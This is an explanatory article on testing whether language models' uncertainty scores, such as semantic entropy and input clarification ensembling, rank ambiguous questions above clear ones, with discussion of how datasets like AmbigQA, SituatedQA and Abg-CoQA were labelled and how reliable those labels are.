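# Testing whether language models' uncertainty scores rank ambiguous questions above clear ones

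## Ambiguous questions, uncertainty scores and the ranking test

Some questions have more than one plausible reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" could be about the country, whose capital is Tbilisi, or the American state, whose capital is Atlanta, while "What is the capital of France?" has only one plausible reading. A large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, will often answer either question straight away. If it is asked about France twenty times, it will almost certainly name Paris each time, in slightly different words. Its answers to twenty repetitions of the Georgia question may split between the two cities, or it may name only one of them.

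Researchers turn this kind of variation into an uncertainty score, a number computed for a question from a model's answers, probabilities or internal states. A higher score means less certainty. If a score reflects ambiguity, it should be higher for the Georgia question than for the France question. Researchers can test this on a larger scale by taking questions that people have labelled ambiguous or clear and checking whether the ambiguous ones tend to rank above the clear ones. An ambiguous question has more than one plausible reading, and the readings can call for different answers. A clear question, which most papers call "unambiguous", has only one plausible reading.

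### Why anyone wants the ranking

*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks "When did the team win the championship?" A system that detects the ambiguity can ask which team the user means, answer for each plausible team, or say which one it is assuming. If it misses the ambiguity, it gives a fluent answer that may be about the wrong team. In medicine, the same mistake could hurt someone. *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?", which leaves out the personal details that determine whether the drug is safe. The paper's "Clarify-Before-Answer" system computes a score before it answers and asks the user for more detail when the score passes a threshold.

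A system that always asked for clarification would avoid guessing, but it would annoy users. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) also uses the Georgia question and compares it with "Where is the Colosseum?" The answers "Rome", "Italy" and "Europe" are all true, but a system that mistook their variety for ambiguity would needlessly ask whether the user meant the city or the country. When Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) evaluated *CLAM*, an early system for selective clarification, a correct answer earned 0.8 points instead of 1 if the system had first asked a needless clarifying question. They acknowledge that the 0.8 is arbitrary. Whatever the right penalty is, a designer wants the system to ask about the most ambiguous inputs, which requires ranking inputs by ambiguity.

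Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models could recognise many ambiguous questions when told to check for ambiguity, but rarely asked for clarification otherwise. They tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When the prompt told the models to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most caught 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the prompt contained only the question, they typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time, and even the models that asked most often sought clarification on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and others of that age or older, so newer ones may behave differently.

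A plain yes-or-no judgement has the drawback of a built-in cut-off. In Su and Cardie's experiment, GPT-4 correctly judged about 90% of the clear questions to be clear but recognised only 15 to 27% of the ambiguous ones, while many of the other models erred in the opposite direction. A graded score lets the designer choose the cut-off.

### From repeated answers to a score

A language model generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model does not store a list of whole answers with their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which produces the "greedy" answer, the usual stand-in for the model's most likely answer. Higher temperatures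 raise the chance of drawing unlikely tokens.

Because the draws are random, asking the model the same question ten times separately can produce different answers. The proportions of the different answers estimate the model's distribution over answers. Drawing ten answers is common. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did so at temperature 0.5 in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) did so at temperature 1 in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. A higher temperature produces more varied answers, so it makes little sense to compare raw scores across the two set-ups.

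Counting answers runs into a snag, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to get around it. A second model compares the sampled answers and puts two of them in the same group if, given the question, each implies the other. Write p(c) for the probability of group c. Semantic entropy is then

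SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

with the sum running over the groups. It is zero when every answer falls in one group, and it grows as the answers spread over more groups and spread more evenly. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping with a model that gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, for an entropy of 0.94. Replace "Rome" with "It's Paris" and the first two answers merge into a group of 0.9, which brings the entropy down to 0.33. In this original version p(c) comes from the model's own probabilities for the sampled answers. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a "discrete" version in which p(c) is just the share of samples in the group. It needs no access to the model's probabilities, and they found that it performs about as well.

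Suppose, then, that ten samples for the Georgia question contain six answers of Tbilisi and four of Atlanta. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.306 + 0.367 ≈ 0.67 nats,

a nat being the unit of entropy when the logarithm is the natural one. Two groups can reach at most ln 2, or about 0.69, when they split evenly, so a 6-to-4 split is already close to the ceiling.

Cole and colleagues computed two simpler numbers from the same kind of sample. The first is the share of sampled answers that match the greedy answer. If the greedy answer is Tbilisi, six of the ten match, so the disagreement is 0.4. The second is the number of distinct answers, here two out of ten. They matched strings exactly, ignoring only capitals and punctuation, so they would count "Tbilisi" and "It's Tbilisi" as different answers. The table below leaves out that complication and assumes that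 the greedy answer belongs to the largest group.

| How ten answers split | Semantic entropy (nats) | Disagreement with greedy answer | Distinct answers ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 9–1 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 6–4 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 6–1–1–1–1 | 1.23 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The scores rank the four rows differently. Counting distinct answers doesn't distinguish one stray slip from a nearly even split, and measuring disagreement with the greedy answer doesn't distinguish a two-way split from a scatter of one-off answers. Semantic entropy separates all four rows, but it is highest for the scatter, which looks to me more like guessing than a question with two readings.

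Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in an answer, and a low product means high uncertainty. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026), for instance, uses one minus the highest such probability among the samples. Longer answers tend to get lower products. Three tokens with probability 0.9 each give 0.73, and ten such tokens give 0.35, though the model was equally sure at every step. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens removes this difference. Farquhar and colleagues see some empirical success for this fix but little theoretical justification. Wording also distorts sequence probability, since a model can be sure the answer is Paris and still divide its probability among several ways of saying so.

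The last common score comes from asking the model directly whether a question is ambiguous, without using its answers to the question. In the CLAM experiments, Kuhn and colleagues showed the model five example questions, each followed by "This question is ambiguous:" and then True or False. They added the new question with the same words after it and used the log-probability of "True" as the score. Chen and colleagues use the probability of "YES" in a similar way. Cole and colleagues had the model produce the label "Ambiguous" or "Unambiguous", and also sampled it repeatedly as a vote. The vote matters for ranking because a single label only divides the questions into two groups, without ordering the questions within each group.

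Some newer scores require extra steps. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents input clarification ensembling (ICE), which measures how much the answers change when different clarifications accompany the question. Liu and colleagues train a small linear classifier on the model's internal activations, which gives a score before the model writes anything.

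### One score, several causes

A model's answers can also split 6 to 4 on a clear question if its knowledge is unreliable. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D. If its ten answers split 6 to 4, the semantic entropy would be 0.67 nats, the same as for Georgia.

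The literature distinguishes total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Total uncertainty is the whole spread of a model's answers, whatever the cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world, and would remain even if the model knew everything relevant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know. Semantic entropy measures total uncertainty, so the score alone can't distinguish the Georgia split from the sotorasib split. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026) make the same criticism of output-based scores in general in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*.

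A model can also give the same answer every time to an ambiguous question. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned only about the later film might well name Johansson in ten out of ten answers, giving an entropy of zero even though the question is ambiguous. The definition of these scores therefore doesn't guarantee that ambiguous questions will rank above clear ones, so researchers have to test whether they do.

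### The test, step by step

1. Collect questions that carry labels. The usual source is the dataset of Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, who took 14,042 questions from NQ-Open, a benchmark built from real Google searches, and found more than half of the benchmark's questions ambiguous. Testers often draw a sample: Hou and colleagues used 200 questions and Chen and colleagues 500.
2. Score every question with the same model, prompt and sampling settings, without showing the model the label. If the prompt contains labelled examples, as in CLAM, they have to come from outside the test set.
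3. Put all the scores in one list and see whether the ambiguous questions tend to sit higher than the clear ones. The usual summary is AUROC, the chance that a random ambiguous question scores above a random clear one, with ties counting half. Scores that carry no information about the label get about 0.5, and a perfect ordering gets 1.

Comparing the two groups' average scores as a shortcut for the last step can mislead. In Hou and colleagues' test, semantic entropy averaged 0.47 on ambiguous questions and 0.24 on clear ones, but the AUROC was only 0.55. Presumably a minority of ambiguous questions with very high entropy raised the average, while most questions in both groups had similar scores.

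### Two other tests that look similar

Most studies of uncertainty scores test whether they predict wrong answers. These studies also report an AUROC, so their results are easy to confuse with those of the ranking test. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, which is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one. They labeled answers rather than questions, so the figure doesn't directly measure how well semantic entropy detects ambiguity. Even a paper on ambiguity can confuse the two tests. Kuhn and colleagues measured how well CLAM separates ambiguous from clear questions, but defined AUROC there in terms of correct and incorrect answers.

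The same high uncertainty score can be a success in the ranking test and a false alarm in error prediction. Staliūnaitė and colleagues quote a question from AmbigQA, "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", whose accepted answers include both "dyslexia" and "anagram". A model that alternates between these answers gets a high uncertainty score even though both are correct. Hou and colleagues accordingly ran the tests separately, using total uncertainty to detect mistakes and an estimate of the aleatoric part to detect ambiguity.

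Calibration, the other related property, is whether stated probabilities are accurate. For example, about 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be right. Cole and colleagues measure it by sorting predictions into ten equal-sized bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. A stated probability that a question is ambiguous can also be tested for calibration, but the result may have little to do with how well it ranks questions. Scores of 0.3 for every ambiguous question and 0.2 for every clear one rank the questions perfectly but are badly calibrated. If half the questions in a set are ambiguous, giving every question a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't rank any question above another. Semantic entropy can't be tested for calibration without being converted, because a value such as 0.67 nats is not a probability.

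## What counts as an ambiguous question, and who decides

The ranking test assumes that someone has already labelled each question correctly as ambiguous or clear. Wrong labels usually pull AUROC towards 0.5, so even a good uncertainty score can get a poor result.

A question counts as ambiguous only if its different readings can have different answers. Without that requirement, almost any sentence would qualify. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) cite an analysis that counted every way words such as "every" and "some" could combine, and found that 5% of the sentences in one collection had at least 650,000 possible meanings each. Liu and colleagues built a dataset of sentence pairs, AmbiEnt, in which ambiguity counts only if it affects whether the first sentence implies or contradicts the second. Hou and colleagues applied a similar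 rule to AmbigInst, their set of ambiguous and clear instructions, and dropped any input that had the same answer under every reading. They kept "Sort the names alphabetically" with a list that includes Courtney Cox and Jennifer Aniston, because Cox comes before Aniston by first name but after her by surname.

Other datasets have been less strict. *CondAmbigQA* (2025) builds its dataset from questions that an earlier one presented as ambiguous. It argues that many "ambiguous" questions in earlier work had answers that did not differ meaningfully, so it used GPT-4o to check whether the ambiguity was genuine and kept 200 questions.

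Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, sort the sources of ambiguity into four types. A question may leave out something it needs ("Ok Google, what's the capital?") or use a name that several things share, such as "the Giants", the name of both a football team and a baseball team. It may leave the perspective open, as in asking when the First World War broke out, which could mean its political or its military beginning. Or it may depend on an unstated standard, as in a request for the best smartwatches of 2023. The last type is closer to vagueness, since nobody could list all the readings of "best". Huang and colleagues use the broader word "underspecified" for all four.

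A question can be ambiguous even when each of its phrases is clear. In their work with Shapley values, Lee and colleagues look for "ambiguous spans", the shortest meaningful phrases with several plausible interpretations. This works for the Giants example but less well for one from Cole and colleagues, "Who won more games between the Packers and the Bears?" Each phrase in that question has one obvious meaning, but the answer depends on the date.

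### Four kinds of question that only look ambiguous

"Name one princess in *Frozen*" has two right answers, Anna and Elsa, but only one reading, and either name would satisfy the asker. It should be labelled clear. *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022), on questions about images, has a useful test for such cases. Annotators decided whether the answers people had given were to the same question or to different ones. Their instructions were to group answers by the underlying question, even if the answers meant different things.

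AmbigQA doesn't always separate questions with several readings from questions with several correct answers. For "Where was snow white and the huntsman filmed?", its annotators gave three answers: the United Kingdom for the principal photography, Marloes Sands Beach for the beach scenes and Gateholm Island for the castle. Each answer comes with a narrower question that it alone answers. This doesn't show that the original question had several readings, because one can write a narrower question for almost any answer ("Name the elder princess in *Frozen*"). The person asking may just have wanted a list of places. Another AmbigQA question, "Who was british pm and viceroy during quit india movement?", is two questions joined by "and". Min and colleagues found such combinations in 3% of a sample of 100 ambiguous questions. A stricter test is whether the answer to one reading would mislead someone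 who meant the other. "What is the capital of Georgia?" passes this test, because "Atlanta" would mislead someone who meant the country. "Name a princess in *Frozen*" fails it, because nobody who asked that would be misled by "Anna".

Conflicting evidence can also produce several answers to a question with one reading. Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", for which the collapse of Roman institutions supports a yes, and Islamic and Carolingian achievements support a no, though part of the dispute is over what "dark" means. Questions with conflicting evidence but one reading should be labelled "clear", preferably with a separate mark for disputed answers. A labeller can also mistake supposedly conflicting evidence for ambiguity. One question in Huang and colleagues' data asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed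 Franz Liszt's father, identifying Liszt only by his nationality and year of birth. The model used as a labeller classed the question as underspecified, on the grounds that the cause of death was contested. Even if it were, the question would have one reading. By contrast, *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) relies on the distinction between conflicting evidence and ambiguity. Its dataset contains only questions that AmbigQA labels unambiguous, because web pages often conflict about those too.

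Some questions have no answer. Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, mention asking who the CEO of Google is at a time before Google existed. The question has one reading and a false assumption, so if every question must be labelled either ambiguous or clear, it should be labelled clear. Leaving it out, as Zhang and Choi did, is probably better, because a model might give a different made-up name each time. Its high uncertainty score would then count as a mistake in a test of ambiguity, even though the uncertainty is justified.

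A question can also be hard for a particular model, but that doesn't change its label. AmbigQA lists one answer to "Who is considered the home team for super bowl 52?", the New England Patriots. One of Min and colleagues' own systems answered the Atlanta Falcons, but the question is still clear. If difficulty could change the label, the same question would be ambiguous for a weak model and clear for a strong one. A question that is both hard and ambiguous is labeled ambiguous.

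### How researchers made the labels

AmbigQA counts a question as ambiguous if workers found more than one plausible answer to it, and as clear if they found only one. Min and colleagues hired full-time workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them search English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to a question. When workers found more than one, they wrote a slightly edited version of the question to go with each answer. For questions that depend on when they are asked, such as "When does the new family guy season come out?", workers covered up to three of the most recent events before January 2018.

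Two workers independently searched for answers to each development and test question, and a third reviewed their lists when they differed. On the development set, the two lists matched exactly for 37% of questions. The reviewer accepted both lists for another 39% and made changes for the remaining 24%, where one worker had missed a valid answer or included an invalid one.

An AmbigQA question can have two accepted lists, one containing a single answer and the other containing two. Min and colleagues use the smaller count in their statistics, which classes the question as clear. A tester who used the larger count would call it ambiguous, so two studies could give the same question opposite labels.

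For AmbigQA, comparing the two workers' lists of answers gave an F1 of 60.8 out of 100, where F1 combines the shares of each worker's answers that the other also found. Two of the paper's authors redid 50 of the reviews, and their answers matched the workers' with an F1 of 89.0. That is reassuring about which answers are valid, but neither figure measures how often people agree that a question is ambiguous.

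How thoroughly workers search for answers also affects the label. Only one worker labeled each training question, with no review, and 47% of those questions were labeled ambiguous, compared with 51% in the development set and 56% in the test set. Min and colleagues think the single worker missed some answers. The test set also contains more difficult questions, which may explain its higher share. Even two workers and a reviewer can miss a reading. AmbigQA gives 1962 as the only answer to a question about when computers first used chips. Min and colleagues later noted that 1962 was the year for a prototype and 1974 for a production machine, and that both could be included.

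AmbigQA lacks some of the most ambiguous questions because workers could skip questions they found too ambiguous, such as "When did the new tax cuts go into effect?" Testing an uncertainty score on AmbigQA therefore shows little about whether it can identify the questions that most need clarification.

Zhang and Choi's dataset, SituatedQA, lost questions from the middle of the range instead. It records whether a question's answer depends on when or where someone asks it. Annotators voted yes, maybe or no, and a question needed two votes for dependence to get that label. Zhang and Choi discarded questions with split votes or a majority of maybes, about 11% of the data, including "What are the measurements of a vintage oil can?" Existing datasets contained few questions that depended on place, so Zhang and Choi made more by deleting place names from ordinary questions.

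Agreement among annotators was fairly good. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62 for dependence on time and 0.56 for dependence on place. But dependence on time isn't quite the same as ambiguity. The capital of Kazakhstan has changed, so a question about it is time-dependent, yet someone who asks today almost certainly means the current capital.

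Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found much lower agreement in *Abg-CoQA*. Two people separately labelled 68 questions, and Cohen's kappa, the version for two annotators, was 0.26. The questions came from conversations about a text, and annotators saw only the previous one or two turns. To find questions likely to be ambiguous, they picked ones that a model answered well with the whole conversation but badly with the shortened one. In one example, "What did she do?" comes after a mention of Meryl Streep's role in *Out of Africa* and could be about the actress or her character. Annotators called 994 of 8,615 questions ambiguous, or 11.5%.

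Kappa is defined as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the share of questions on which the annotators agree and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose both annotators called 11.5% of questions ambiguous, the rate in the full dataset. Chance agreement would be 0.115² + 0.885² ≈ 0.80, and a kappa of 0.26 would mean that they actually agreed on about 85% of the questions. Most of that agreement would be on clear questions. When one annotator called a question ambiguous, the other would have done so only about a third of the time. The estimate is rough, with so few questions, but it suggests that another annotator would have picked a rather different set of ambiguous questions.

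Some of the Abg-CoQA labels also fit the definition poorly. For 11% of the ambiguous questions, annotators could think of only one reply to their own clarifying question. Guo and colleagues explain that these annotators mainly wanted to confirm a reading they already thought very likely.

Liu and colleagues relied on trained annotators for AmbiEnt. They wrote or collected 142 sentence pairs themselves and used InstructGPT to generate many more that were likely to be ambiguous. Two of 37 linguistics students annotated each generated pair, and one of the paper's authors merged their annotations. Of the 2,616 generated pairs, 1,503 were kept, giving a final dataset of 1,645 pairs, 35% of them ambiguous. Four of the paper's authors, who had designed the task, also labelled the same 50 pairs separately. They agreed only moderately on some relations between the sentences, with kappas ranging from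 0.44 to 0.65 depending on the relation.

Liu and colleagues then showed the ambiguous pairs to crowdworkers, nine for each pair. One pair was "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are not a couple." Asked for a single label, four workers saw a contradiction and five did not. When the first sentence said that John and Anna were married to each other, all nine saw a contradiction. Across the dataset, agreement between workers (kappa) rose from 0.12 on the ambiguous pairs to 0.67 on the clarified ones. When workers saw readings written out, they accepted 96.7% of the true ones as possible, but also 46.7% of the decoys, which were rough paraphrases of the original sentence. So people can usually recognise a second reading, but a worker who has to choose one answer may never mention it.

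Hou and colleagues had ChatGPT propose ambiguous instructions for AmbigInst and kept 15 after removing unsuitable ones by hand. They also took ten clear instructions from an existing dataset and reworded them to remove any remaining ambiguity. Each instruction comes with about 15 inputs, for a total of 364. For the ranking test, the dataset is effectively smaller than that, because all the inputs for an instruction share its label, and a score that misjudges the instruction may get all of them wrong.

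Huang and colleagues used a model to do the labelling. They compared ten models on 855 questions with existing human labels, about half of them underspecified, and chose Qwen3-4B, a small open model that got 71% right. It got 77% right on 150 questions that a co-author, an expert in formal linguistics, had checked. They then ran it on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset that isn't supposed to be ambiguous, and it flagged 15.9% of them as underspecified. Staliūnaitė and colleagues followed the same procedure to label the tens of thousands of TriviaQA questions in their experiments.

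An accuracy of 71% is too low to find a small minority of questions reliably. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10% of clear questions as underspecified. An accuracy of 71% on a balanced set would then mean that it misses about 48% of the underspecified ones. If about 14% of TriviaQA questions were really underspecified, a model with those error rates would flag 15.9% of the dataset. That is 159 of every 1,000 questions, and about 86 of those 159 would be clear. The real error rates on TriviaQA may be better or worse, and the share of flagged questions that are clear depends heavily on them.

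The model went wrong on at least one flagged question, which asks who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride". The question confuses two pieces, one by Mendelssohn and one by Wagner, so there was a reason to flag it. But the model's list of possible readings also included a version of "Here Comes the Bride" from a 1935 film of *The Wizard of Oz*, although the famous film came out in 1939.

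| Dataset | Who set the labels | Share ambiguous | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Paid workers searching Wikipedia | 47–56% | F1 of 60.8 between workers' answers |
| SituatedQA | Annotators' votes | 28–46% | Kappa 0.56–0.62 |
| Abg-CoQA | Crowdworkers with a shortened conversation | 11.5% | Kappa 0.26 |
| AmbiEnt | Linguistics students and the authors | 35% | Kappa 0.44–0.65 |
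| AmbigInst | ChatGPT and the authors | 59% of inputs | Manual filtering |
| TriviaQA sample | Qwen3-4B | 15.9% | 71–77% accuracy on other questions |

The shares differ partly because the questions differ and partly because the labellers looked for different things. Huang and colleagues didn't use AmbigQA to train or choose their labeller, because they thought its annotators had applied inconsistent thresholds and that searching Wikipedia had led them to an unusually fine-grained notion of ambiguity. The only AmbigQA examples they used were some uncontroversial ones in the set their linguist checked.

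### Is any question completely clear?

Cole and colleagues suggest that all queries may be somewhat ambiguous, after finding that several methods failed to predict AmbigQA's labels well. People who type a question into a search engine normally think they have said enough. Those who ask "Where is the world cup going to be?" usually want to know the host country, but a fan who lives there may want to know the cities. Cole and colleagues conclude that ambiguity depends on the interpreter as well as on the question.

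Nearly any question has a second reading. Even "What is the capital of France?" could be about 1942, when the government sat in Vichy. The word "plausible" in the definition excludes such readings but sets no minimum likelihood. If two annotators agree that one asker in twenty means the host cities, they could still label the World Cup question differently because they use different thresholds. This probably explains some of the disagreement in the datasets.

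The ranking test is still worthwhile. "What's the capital?" with no country named is far more ambiguous than the question about France, and a useful score should rank it higher. But ambiguity comes in degrees, and a two-way label splits it into two groups, so mistakes near the dividing line are weaker evidence against a score than mistakes on the obvious cases.

### Ambiguous to whom?

AmbigQA's labels reflect what a diligent researcher would find. Min and colleagues acknowledge that many of the ambiguities become apparent only after reading Wikipedia. Their leading example, which asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, seems clear until one learns that the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November. Min and colleagues also trained a classifier, built on the older language model BERT, to recognise ambiguous questions from their wording alone.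 It was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing the more common label.

A researcher's label suits a system that should report every defensible answer. It also makes the ranking test partly a test of knowledge, because a model that has learned only the November 16 date will give it every time, and its low uncertainty score will count against it. That penalty seems harsh for a system that must decide whether to ask a clarifying question, since few people who want to know when a film came out would welcome a question about the premiere.

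One could instead call a question ambiguous if the tested model itself identifies more than one reading. This would show whether the score reflects the model's knowledge, but it would miss ambiguities the model can't identify. For a model with information about only one *Jungle Book* film, the question about the snake's voice would count as clear. The labels would also change with every new model. Using one model to label questions for another avoids some of these problems, but related models may share mistakes. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used a Qwen model to label TriviaQA and included Qwen3-14B among the models they tested. They also tested a Llama model, which gives some protection against a result that holds only within the Qwen family.

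The judgement of ordinary readers is probably the best label for deciding whether a system should ask a clarifying question, because they resemble the people who will use it. The ideal judge would be the person who asked the original question, but AmbigQA's annotators could not consult the Google users whose questions they labelled. A panel of readers is the nearest substitute. It would help to show the panel the candidate interpretations and ask which one they would have meant, since the AmbiEnt workers recognised interpretations that they might not have thought of themselves. Keeping the individual votes would also preserve the borderline questions that Zhang and Choi discarded.

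## Which kind of uncertainty should rise with ambiguity

A low AUROC counts against an uncertainty score only if its designers meant the score to measure ambiguity. Semantic entropy measures the whole spread of a model's answers, so it should only partly separate ambiguous questions from clear ones. A score that measured only the model's ignorance shouldn't separate them at all if the model knows equally much about both groups.

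### What each kind of score should do

Imagine a test set in which the model has the facts it needs for half of the clear questions and half of the ambiguous ones. Where it lacks a fact, its answers split evenly between two guesses. Each ambiguous question has two readings with different answers, and the model's answers divide evenly between the readings. The entropies, in nats, would be:

| Question | Spread across readings | Spread from ignorance | Total |
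|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, facts known | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear, facts unknown | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Ambiguous, facts known | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Ambiguous, facts unknown | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

The spread across readings ranks every ambiguous question above every clear one, so its AUROC is 1. The spread from ignorance is the same in both groups, so its AUROC is 0.5. Total uncertainty has an AUROC of 0.875, because it is the same for an ambiguous question with known facts as for a clear question with unknown ones. Real models will usually do worse, since they often stick to one reading. If this model stuck to one reading on half of the ambiguous questions, the AUROC of its total uncertainty would fall to just under 0.7.

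The expected AUROC of 0.5 for a measure of ignorance assumes that the model knows the relevant facts equally often for ambiguous and clear questions. If the model lacked the facts for 80% of the ambiguous questions but only 50% of the clear ones, a pure measure of ignorance would reach 0.65 without detecting any ambiguity. If a tester has ruled out such a difference, a high AUROC is evidence against a supposedly epistemic score, because the score must be measuring something besides ignorance.

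Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human annotators about as well as the aleatoric ones did. Whether a score is called aleatoric or epistemic is therefore weak evidence of what it measures.

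Aleatoric uncertainty is also broader than ambiguity. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) studies questions with several correct answers, such as which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, and sets aside ambiguity that a clarification could resolve. One of its questions asks for the name of one princess in *Frozen*, which is clear but has two right answers. A perfect measure of aleatoric uncertainty would give that question a high score, and the ranking test would count the score as a mistake. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) goes further and counts variation among equally correct phrasings as aleatoric. The score that should get an AUROC near 1 is narrower and rises only when different readings of a question lead to different answers.

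### Splitting the uncertainty with several models

The standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty uses an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same task. Write Y for the answer and H(Y) for the entropy of the answers pooled across the models. Then

H(Y) = I(Y; model) + mean H(Y given model).

I(Y; model) is the mutual information between the answer and the model, meaning the average drop in the answer's entropy from learning which model produced it. It is large when the models' predictions differ, while the second term is large when each model spreads its probability over several answers. The equation holds for any set of models, but calling the first term epistemic and the second aleatoric requires further assumptions.

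Hou and colleagues explain the usual reasoning, which is that training pushes each model towards the true distribution of answers. If all the models reach it, they agree, so the first term is zero and the spread within each model matches the true spread of answers. If they fall short, they should disagree, because their different starting points should lead to different mistakes. The labels therefore assume that models that haven't learned the true distribution make different mistakes, and that the spread within a model reflects real variation in the answers rather than the model's lack of knowledge.

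Neither assumption is safe. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) found that an ensemble on a simple prediction task became confident about the wrong distribution because none of its members could represent the right one. Language models trained on much the same web text could similarly share a misconception, and their agreement would then look like knowledge.

Disagreement can also come from ambiguity. Suppose one model always answers "Tbilisi" to the question about Georgia's capital and another always answers "Atlanta". The mutual information is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two models, so the ensemble method would classify all the uncertainty as ignorance. But if half the people who ask mean the country and half mean the state, the average of the two models' predictions matches the true distribution exactly. Tomov and colleagues prove more generally that, however much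 the members of an ensemble disagree, there is a true distribution that their average matches exactly.

Training several large models takes a lot of compute. Hou and colleagues instead gave one model five different sets of worked examples in the prompt and treated the results as five models. The term meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty averaged 0.13 on both ambiguous and clear AmbigQA questions.

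### Splitting it with clarifications

Input clarification ensembling, or ICE, keeps the model fixed and varies the question instead. It works as follows.

1. A language model writes a set of clarifications. For "Who is the president of this country?", one of them might be "This country refers to the US." Hou and colleagues used GPT-4 for AmbigQA, showing it the 16 most similar questions as examples, and also tried a small Llama model trained on AmbigQA's own clarifications.
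2. The model under test answers the question once for each clarification, or rather several times, since each clarification needs its own sample of answers. Hou and colleagues drew ten at temperature 0.5.
3. A language model groups the answers by meaning.
4. The tester computes the entropy of the answers under each clarification, averages these entropies, and subtracts the average from the entropy of all the answers pooled.

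With C for the clarification, the decomposition is

H(Y) = I(Y; C) + mean H(Y given C).

This decomposition has the same form as the ensemble equation, but the labels are swapped. In the ensemble equation, disagreement between models is the epistemic part, whereas here disagreement between clarifications, I(Y; C), is the aleatoric part and serves as the ambiguity score. The average entropy that remains after clarification is the epistemic part.

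Suppose a model is asked who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, and it slightly confuses the two films. If told that the question is about the 1967 film, it answers Holloway with probability 0.9 and Johansson with probability 0.1. If told that it is about the 2016 film, it reverses these probabilities. By contrast, a model that is unsure whether the drug sotorasib targets KRAS G12C or KRAS G12D gives each answer probability 0.5, whatever clarification it gets.

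| | Under clarification 1 | Under clarification 2 | Total entropy | Mean entropy after clarification | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jungle Book* | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Sotorasib | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Both questions have a total entropy of 0.69 nats, so semantic entropy computed from the pooled answers would give them the same score. The mutual information is 0.37 for the ambiguous question and zero for the clear one. The remaining 0.325 for the *Jungle Book* question is the model's uncertainty about who was in which film, which would remain even if the asker named the film.

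Clarifications don't isolate ambiguity without the subtraction. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about INTENT-SIM, Zhang and Choi's method for simulating what a user might have meant. As the paper describes it, INTENT-SIM takes the entropy of the answers pooled over the simulated intentions and subtracts nothing, so it would give both questions in the table a score of 0.69.

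The total in ICE comes from answers to clarified questions, which can differ a great deal, so it isn't the entropy of the answers to the plain question. A model that always answers "Johansson" to the plain question may still answer "Holloway" when the question specifies "the 1967 film", so ICE can detect an ambiguity that repeated sampling of the plain question would miss.

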